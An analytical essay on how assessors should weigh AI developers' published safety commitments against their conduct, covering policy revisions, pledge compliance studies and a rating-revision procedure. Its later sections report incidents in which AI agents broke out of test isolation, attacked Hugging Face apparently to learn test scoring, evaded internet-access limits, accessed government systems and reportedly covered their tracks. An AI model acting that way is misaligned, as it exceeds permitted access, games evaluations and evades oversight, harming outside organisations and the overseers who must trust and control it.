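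Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it, so critics can reasonably say it moved the goalposts. Still, on the day it announced that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. Its later Risk Reports should help show whether it dropped the duty to make an affirmative case about misaligned models or moved that duty to another document, which depends on whether their arguments are as thorough as an affirmative case would have been.

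Anthropic has kept adjusting the remaining threshold. In version 3.1, it clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the substance, but the reading it chose is probably harder to satisfy, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

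Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold increase:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, and growth multiplies from year to year:

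doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

So AI systems would have to help produce roughly an 81-fold increase in a year, rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic also added a second way to reach the threshold, which makes it easier to reach, at least in principle. Its models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

This definition matters outside the table because it is also meant to match Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 determines when external review becomes compulsory and when the two commitments to delay apply. An assessor who finds a changed definition should search the whole document for the term.

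The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons has become easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, the weapons' consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, which lowers the bar. But the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which seems harder than giving significant help. When Anthropic revised this threshold in May, it said it wanted to track the threat more closely.

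Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the new threshold is stricter overall. A rater could ask Anthropic whether any of its models crosses only one version of the threshold. If a model crosses only the old one, the revision had a practical effect, whatever its purpose.

Anthropic gave no reason in version 3.0 for some other changes. Williams and Freund note that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and dropped its references to cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability under active assessment. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

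### Correction or retreat

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one company can't keep the overall risk from AI low. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic adds that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this unclear persuades few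 people.

Anthropic also doubts that it could have met the old policy's higher standards alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined and could have defined them in a way that made them easy to reach, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intention.

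According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from implied commitments to pause. Another justification they describe is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company may describe a risk more honestly if admitting it doesn't trigger such measures.

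This is a good argument, but the revised policy only partly solves the problem. Anthropic still takes on extra duties when it declares a model highly capable, including possible delays and an external review, so it has some reason to decide that its models are not highly capable.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept and honoured the commitment, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they think is best. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards.

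They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have warned governments more convincingly than a Risk Report that describes high risks while defending a launch. They add that if Anthropic sees this as a collective action problem, it should lobby harder for regulation than it has.

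The significance of the revision depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely. If they are right, dropping the commitment changed little in practice, but raters who had given Anthropic credit for it had been too generous for years, so the revision is evidence about the old rating as much as about current practice. If Anthropic would have paused, the revision removed a real safeguard in February 2026. The pauses by AI developers later that year don't settle the question, because companies can also pause without having promised to.

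The rewrite may also affect other developers. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the Risk Reports. An assessor can check whether this happens by looking at what other companies change in their next revisions.

### Weakened commitments at xAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic explained its changes. xAI and Google DeepMind each published a new version of their framework in 2025, while SaferAI's team was scoring frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. The table shows their main examples.

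| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks of safeguards, repeat tests by outsiders, outside audit |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement | Escalation, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Would update its safety arguments through new tests and threat models | "May" update them if it considers this necessary | Monitoring of safeguards |
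| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold gave a figure, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors' risks | May weigh its added risk against competitors' when deciding on a launch | Risk tolerance |

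These changes lowered scores on five of the 65 criteria for xAI and four for Google DeepMind. If all the criteria had equal weight and each of these scores had fallen by 25 points, xAI's overall score would have dropped by 1.9 percentage points and Google DeepMind's by 1.5. Readers would hardly notice such small drops in the overall scores, but they would see from the individual criteria that xAI no longer committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards.

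Under its provision on competitors, Google DeepMind's decisions, like Anthropic's, can depend on what other companies do. Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure themselves against each other, any company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. OpenAI has also dropped a commitment. An early version of its framework included a team effort dedicated to finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the version they scored.

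They acknowledge that a company might simplify a public document while improving its internal processes, or discover that a commitment was badly designed. But they object that outsiders can't tell these cases from a real weakening unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as proof that a company can do so.

However, a change can be harmful even when the developer explains it. Anthropic made a larger change than either xAI or Google DeepMind and explained it at length. Raters should credit the explanation under transparency and still lower the score for the commitment itself.

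### What the law makes visible

California's Senate Bill 53 makes silent revisions riskier. The law, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. A company that rewrote its framework as xAI did in 2025 would now have to give its reasons if the changes counted as material. The law doesn't define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

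Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because the fine applies only to breaking commitments, however weak they are, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Some future revisions may therefore have more to do with legal risk than with any change in safety work.

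Assessors also have to check which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its responsible scaling policy as voluntary and deals with Senate Bill 53 in a separate compliance framework. It could revise one without the other. An assessor who follows only the better-known policy might miss a change to the text that regulators can enforce, or mistake a change in the voluntary policy for a change in a legal duty.

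Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Each time signatories update their framework, they must record how and why they changed it, with a version number and a date. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the updated version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office learns of a change sooner than California's deadline requires, but the public may not, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

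Independent trackers can fill some of the gaps. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors AI companies' policy pages and logs changes to them. Such a tracker regularly saves a copy of each page and marks how it differs from the previous one. It can catch an edit that a company made without a new version number or hasn't yet explained. But software that compares text marks a corrected comma in the same way as a change from "would" to "may", so somebody still has to ask the five questions to judge which changes matter.

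Raters can also save their own dated copy of every framework at each evidence cut-off, which takes little effort. They would then have a reliable starting point for the next comparison, even if a company removed the old version from its website.

### From the text to practice

If a rater scores published commitments and a company changes "will" to "may", the old score is wrong from that day, and the rater can correct it without estimating any probabilities. The likelihood ratio is useful for judging whether what the company does in practice has also changed, because the revision is uncertain evidence of that.

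Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of companies whose ratings overstate their safety practices loosen a commitment in a given year and explain why, and that 30% of other companies do the same. The likelihood ratio is 40/30, or about 1.3, so an assessor who saw a 20% chance that a company's rating was too generous should raise it to 25% after such a change. Now suppose that 12% of the overrated companies loosen a commitment without explanation shortly before launching a model that would have triggered it, compared with 3% of the others. The ratio is 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

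The wording could be identical in both cases, but the timing and explanation would differ. An assessor should therefore record the date of each revision, the company's stated reasons for it, and which models the company was about to launch.

A company can reduce the remaining uncertainty by disclosing whether the revision led it to stop any test, remove any safeguard or move any staff, whether a model had crossed the old threshold or come close, and who inside the company objected and what happened to the objection. An auditor can verify the first two points fairly easily, because tests and safeguards leave records.

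Anthropic has made part of this work possible for outsiders. It published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, and has to publish another every three to six months. A rater can list the safeguards in the first report and check whether the later ones still include them. If one has disappeared without a mention, Anthropic has broken a commitment it made after the rewrite. Even if every safeguard is still listed, the rater is relying on Anthropic's own account until an outside reviewer has checked it.

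## How published commitments weigh against conduct

AI developers sometimes behave better or worse than their published commitments suggest. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, and that summer it paused part of its training. When a developer's conduct conflicts with its commitments, an assessor has to decide how much to trust the commitments, which depends partly on how well AI companies have kept their promises so far.

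### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept the commitments.

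The commitments are vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For example, they turned the commitment on risks to society into four questions, including whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if it had published enough by 31 December 2024 to show it met the indicator.

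Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest with their colleagues. Two people awarding points by coin flip would agree on 50%, so this is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, though the researchers call it substantial. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

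The table shows the percentage of indicators each company met. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. "Flaw reports" covers rewards for outsiders who find problems, and "marking" covers ways to label AI-made audio and images.

| Company | Red-teaming | Sharing information | Securing weights | Flaw reports | Marking | Public reporting | Risks to society | Society's challenges | Overall |
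|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 83 |
| Anthropic | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Google | 67 | 75 | 33 | 50 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 67 | 77 |
| Microsoft | 33 | 75 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 73 |
| Amazon | 33 | 75 | 33 | 50 | 100 | 86 | 75 | 33 | 67 |
| Meta | 67 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 67 |
| IBM | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 50 | 67 | 53 |
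| Nvidia | 67 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 57 | 75 | 67 | 50 |
| Palantir | 0 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 43 | 50 | 33 | 47 |
| Cohere | 33 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 0 | 43 |
| Scale AI | 33 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 43 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| Adobe | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 43 | 25 | 33 | 37 |
| Inflection | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 43 | 50 | 0 | 37 |
| Stability AI | 33 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 57 | 25 | 0 | 37 |
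| Apple | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| Average | 35 | 53 | 23 | 34 | 92 | 64 | 55 | 35 | 53 |

Palantir's score is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give it all three points for securing model weights in their tables but none in their text. Without those points, its overall score would be 37% and the average for securing model weights would fall from 23% to 17%.

The high scores for marking are misleading, because eight companies got all four points without making any audio or visual models. Those points add 13 percentage points to an overall score. If the researchers had dropped the indicators that didn't apply, one of these companies with 11 points would have scored 27% instead of 37%.

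Companies did best on commitments that also suited their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

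The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Companies that already did more safety work may have been readier to sign, so this gap doesn't show that signing changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fit the commitments better.

The average of 53% may understate how many promises companies kept, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. They may have kept others without disclosing it, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it protects its weights.

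The scores can also be too generous. The researchers ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, and they credited helpful steps even if a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So the study is a good record of what companies have documented, but an assessor can't use it to decide how to weigh a promise against contrary conduct, because it leaves most of that conduct out.

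### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that outsiders could check more easily, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below those thresholds.

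How well companies kept these promises depends on what an assessor counts:

- Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. An older copy of METR's list also included Nvidia, which suggests that at least one company published late.
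- Only six of the original 16 had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge by the deadline of 10 February 2025, according to The Midas Project (2025). Meta had published a framework but was among the ten that fell short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.
- Fewer companies have put most of their framework into practice. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own survey answer.

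The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models is harder to check. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. Some of the revised pledges allow an exception when competitors are careless, which the Seoul promise does not.

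Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can technically keep the Seoul promise by raising them. To show that a company had broken the promise, an assessor would need evidence that one of its models had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and usually only the company has that evidence.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

A promise with a number in it should be easier to check. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), for example, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to research led by its new Superalignment team.

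*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team who said the team never received close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more in between. Five of the sources supported Jan Leike's complaint about computing power. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, citing an investigation by The New Yorker, later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

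These reports are damaging, but OpenAI's wording makes it hard to prove that it broke the promise. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The share The New Yorker reported would break the promise on the first two readings but fit the third. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count computing power that other teams used.

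The promise also became less demanding as the company grew, because the 20% referred only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that computing power had doubled every year since then, the promised amount would have equalled 2.5% of the company's total by July 2026.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, so it is hard to believe the company was saving most of the computing power for later. It probably broke the promise as most readers understood it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how much computing power it has used for this research since July 2023.

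OpenAI nevertheless came first in the White House study, which covered evidence up to the end of 2024. The 20% pledge was not one of the White House commitments, so the researchers had no reason to score it. But the case shows that a company can score well on its published documents while people inside it describe a serious failure.

### Why commitments still deserve some credit

Promises still have value despite this record, because they give people something to enforce, even if the company made them mainly to look good.

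Staff can cite a promise when they object to what their managers do. The Index's reviewers gave credit for whistleblowing policies that cover violations of a company's safety framework, and employees can report a violation only if the company has set a rule. Promises also help journalists. If OpenAI had said only that it took the problem seriously, Kahn's sources would have had no number to compare with the team's budget.

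Regulators and courts can do more about a broken commitment when a law backs it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about incidents. An assessor who looked only at voluntary commitments would miss OpenAI's legal duty to report.

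Legal duties have gaps as well. Under both laws, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. A developer could argue that a serious break-in by its models met neither definition.

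Companies can also make their promises easier to enforce. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They suggest that companies publicly report their progress, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but the researchers don't treat the page as proof that the company has kept them.

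### Why commitments are a poor guide to practice

The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", but its evidence supports a narrower claim. It compared reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. The comparison shows that leaders' statements are a poor guide to what their companies do when safety conflicts with profit. It doesn't show that the companies' safety practices are poor, since a company can lobby against a safety law and still test its models carefully.

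A headline can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Cumming announced the winter Index under the headline that practices fell short of public commitments, but in the text he compares them mainly with emerging global standards. A company can fall short of those standards without breaking a commitment if it never accepted them.

Giving companies credit for a pledge as soon as they publish it can encourage empty pledges, because a company benefits immediately and is penalized only if someone later catches it breaking the pledge. In the Index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework, and the reviewers gave them little credit for signing or endorsing other commitments. One reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference".

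### Costly signals

Economists use the term costly signal for an action that reveals something about a person or company because others would have to give up too much to copy it. A promise doesn't help an assessor tell a careful developer from a careless one if the careless one can make it without giving anything up. An action that requires giving up a lot of revenue or time is better evidence, because a careless developer is less likely to take it.

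For a promise, the important cost is the cost of breaking it:

expected cost of breaking a promise = chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a developer has promised to delay a launch if a test goes badly, and the delay would cost it $50 million. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and would face California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, the expected fine for breaking the promise is $100,000, and keeping the promise would cost 500 times as much. The fine alone won't make a careless company keep the promise unless the company also fears losing customers, staff or its reputation.

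An assessor can use likelihood ratios to compare how much a company's promises and its conduct should change an assessment. In an invented example, 80% of companies whose ratings are too generous promise to pause if a model proves dangerous, and 90% of the others do. The ratio is 80/90, or about 0.9, so an assessor who saw a 20% chance that a rating was too generous should lower it only to 18% after such a promise. Now suppose that 10% of the overrated companies would give up a large contract to keep a safety rule, compared with 40% of the others. The ratio is 0.25, so if the company gave up such a contract, the assessor should lower the original 20% to 6%.

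According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model in 2026 because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The refusal was a costly signal, and it is better evidence that Anthropic takes limits on those uses seriously than any sentence in its policies.

A developer's willingness to lose money over its rules doesn't show an assessor that it can tell whether customers are following them. After Anthropic had shown that willingness, journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

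The company also has to give up more than it gains. A company that turns down a contract may attract staff and customers who admire the decision, and one that announces a delay may have a model that wasn't ready anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a company gave up overall.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents and then stopped some of their work, which tested these ideas.

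Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

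Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had therefore failed to isolate the agents, and it took a week after the attack ended to connect them to it. The Future of Life Institute had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The reviewers may have been right that OpenAI tested for more risks than its competitors, but it hadn't made this test safe to run.

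OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models OpenAI planned to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its Astra model to selected customers on 3 September.

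In another incident on 20 September, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them that involves operating tools. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

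On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

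### Good practice or earlier failure

Each of these decisions can count for or against the company.

| Decision | Evidence of good practice | Evidence of earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | It also delayed its largest planned run | It had failed to isolate its agents and took a week to connect them with the attack |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | It gave up several weeks of this training and disclosed the break-ins | Badly configured tests had affected real organisations since April |
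| OpenAI pauses more widely in September | It stopped the affected run and much other work | The incident came 23 days after it restarted its largest run |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests found the problem before the public release | Its training had produced a model that didn't reliably respect limits |

An assessor can treat an incident and the company's response to it as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious incident happens at 30% of companies whose ratings are too generous and at 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a 20% probability that the company is overrated rises to 43%. Suppose also that after such an incident, half of the overrated companies pause, and three-quarters of the others do. A pause then has a ratio of 50/75, or two-thirds, and lowers the probability from 43% to 33%. Carrying on as before has a ratio of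 50/25, or 2, and raises the probability from 43% to 60%.

With these figures, a company that pauses after an incident deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but less than it did before the incident. An assessor who counted only the pause would reward the company for having had the incident.

If the report is accurate, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of good practice among the four. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a launch before the public could use the model. The other three decisions followed incidents. A company under heavy public scrutiny may also lose less by pausing than by carrying on, so those pauses probably involved less sacrifice than they seemed to.

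News reports disagree about what prompted OpenAI's September pause, and therefore about how quickly it acted. Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's own report, linked the pause to the incident on 20 September, which would mean OpenAI acted within five days. The Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which would mean OpenAI waited much longer. An assessor should find out which account is right before giving OpenAI credit for a quick response.

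Anthropic's summer pause doesn't show that its old pledge was unnecessary. The pledge covered models that became too capable for their safeguards, whereas the pause followed tests that went wrong. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if it had to stop its best model while a competitor went ahead, which is the situation the February revision addressed.

Outsiders also know more about the incidents than about the pauses. METR and Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face, but the public relies mostly on the companies' own statements about what they stopped and for how long. An auditor could check those statements against records of computing use, which would show whether a company left its machines idle or moved them to other training.

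### An order of weight

An assessor can rank evidence by asking how hard it would be for a careless company to produce it.

| Evidence, from most to least weight | Example | What a careless company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified conduct | METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack | Deceive an outside investigator |
| Enforceable commitments | Reporting critical incidents to California within 15 days | Risk a fine |
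| Specific voluntary commitments | Publishing a safety framework by February 2025 | Risk public embarrassment |
| General statements | Supporting a pause if all the main developers agree to one | Almost nothing |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would stop only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them said what would start or end a pause. These statements may influence governments, but they shouldn't raise a company's rating.

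Until somebody checks it, a company's account of its own conduct, such as OpenAI's statement that it paused training, deserves about as much weight as a specific voluntary commitment. An admission of failure deserves more weight, because companies rarely invent failures. Anthropic, for example, had little reason to say that its models had broken into three organisations unless they had.

The order applies only to evidence about the same practice. METR's findings should outweigh anything OpenAI had written about keeping its agents isolated, but they are not evidence of how well OpenAI protects its model weights. Letting one verified failure determine every part of a rating would be a mistake similar to giving credit for every promise.

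### When the order fails

The order is least useful when conduct is hidden. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose the amount. If an assessor has no evidence of conduct, a specific commitment may be the best evidence available, and it deserves some weight as long as the assessor labels it as a promise.

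Raters can also show how much they don't know by publishing a range. Meta scored 67% in the White House study and got none of the three points for securing weights. If it met all three indicators without disclosing it, its score would be 77%. Readers learn more from a range of 67% to 77% than from either number alone, and Meta could narrow the range by letting an auditor check its weight security.

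A company whose safeguards work may never have an incident or a reason to pause, so an assessor who gave credit only for dramatic acts of restraint would overlook its good conduct. It would be fairer to rely on routine evidence, such as an outside check that the company isolates its models properly during tests.

Past conduct is also weak evidence of how a company will act in situations it hasn't faced. No developer has a record of handling AI systems that can replace all of its researchers, so an assessor has to rely partly on what each company has promised to do and on who could hold it to that promise.

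A specific voluntary commitment can deserve more weight than an enforceable one. A company may be able to ignore a legal duty if it is unclear when the duty applies and the fine is small. A voluntary promise to publish a particular report on a particular date may be harder to ignore, because anyone can see whether the report has appeared.

Finally, withdrawing a promise is conduct, and outsiders can verify it by comparing the company's earlier and later texts. A company can easily make a promise, but withdrawing one usually attracts criticism, so a company that does it probably has a reason. An assessor who gave a pledge little credit when the company made it should still investigate when the company drops it.

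## How to combine events into a revised rating

After judging several events separately, an assessor has to decide whether together they justify changing a rating. The following procedure needs no inside access, so a small organisation could use it.

1. Log each event and verify it.
2. Assign it to the part of the rating it affects.
3. Ask the company about it and set a deadline for the reply.
4. Group events that share a cause.
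5. Weigh each group with a likelihood ratio.
6. Compare the resulting probability with a threshold.
7. Publish the decision and the reasons for it.
8. Set a date for reviewing the decision.

OpenAI is a good test case because many events occurred after the Index's cut-off on 3 June 2026, and some of them were favourable. The Index gave OpenAI a score of 2.28, a C. The hypothesis is that this grade overstates OpenAI's present practice, either because practice has declined since June or because the reviewers misjudged it at the time.

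The assessor needs to state the hypothesis precisely enough that someone can check it later. One version is that a panel with all the current evidence would lower at least one of OpenAI's six domain grades by a full letter, such as from C+ to D+.

Every probability, likelihood ratio and cost in the calculation is an illustrative assumption, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

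### Logging and verifying events

A log entry should record what happened, when it happened, when the public learned of it, who reported it and what the company disputes. An event and its public disclosure can be months apart. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that an OpenAI review after the Hugging Face incident found that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems in June. One model retrieved internal files and credentials from Services Australia, a government agency, although OpenAI said the model did not access individual medical records.

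An event in June could fall on either side of the cut-off. It belongs in the log either way, because the reviewers didn't know about it. If it happened on 1 June, it is evidence that they misjudged OpenAI's practice, but if it happened on 20 June, it may be evidence of a decline.

Assessors should count independent accounts, not articles. ABC News and several other outlets ran the same wire report on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, so their articles count as one account. Evidence from outside the company is worth looking for. The Standard mentions a report by Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity firm, which found that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. An assessor should read the firm's own report before relying on this finding.

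The log for OpenAI might look like this. The last column lists what the assessor would still need to find out.

| Event | Main domain | Established | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety leaves and safety merges with research | Safety frameworks | The new reporting line | Whether safety staff can still delay a launch |
| Hugging Face and related incidents | Current harms | OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems | Whether the repairs work |
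| David Robinson resigns | Risk assessment | He led the writing of safety reports and published his reasons | How widely colleagues share his view |
| Training pauses and shelved release | Safety frameworks | OpenAI announced the pauses | How much work stopped |
| Paul Christiano joins the board | Governance | He sits on the safety committee | Whether the committee acts differently |
| Three safety researchers dismissed | Governance | OpenAI dismissed them | Why |

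### Assigning events to domains

An event may not belong in the domain that seems obvious. Of the four indicators in the Index's governance domain, one covers the company's legal structure and mandate and three cover whistleblowing. None covers who runs safety. The closest match for OpenAI's merger is an indicator in the safety frameworks domain, which covers clear ownership of risks and independent oversight. But the reviewers grade published frameworks in that domain, so they might give the merger no weight. An assessor who thinks it should count has to explain that they are departing from the Index's method.

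The Hugging Face incident could be counted three times, because the Future of Life Institute has indicators, each in a different domain, for how a company responds to major incidents, how it controls misaligned models during internal use, and how it reports serious incidents to governments. An assessor who took a full letter grade off each domain for the same break-in would lower OpenAI's overall score by half a point, to 1.78, a C-.

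Assigning each fact about an event to the relevant category is better than assigning the whole event to one. The harm to Hugging Face belongs under current harms, and the missing controls belong under existential safety. If OpenAI notified the authorities promptly, its information sharing grade shouldn't fall.

The grade may also already reflect the weakness an event exposes. In July, the Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before using it widely, and gave the company only a D+ for existential safety. A failure of internal controls would probably not have surprised the reviewers much. The incident casts more doubt on OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, the domain in which the company ranked first.

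### The company's right of reply

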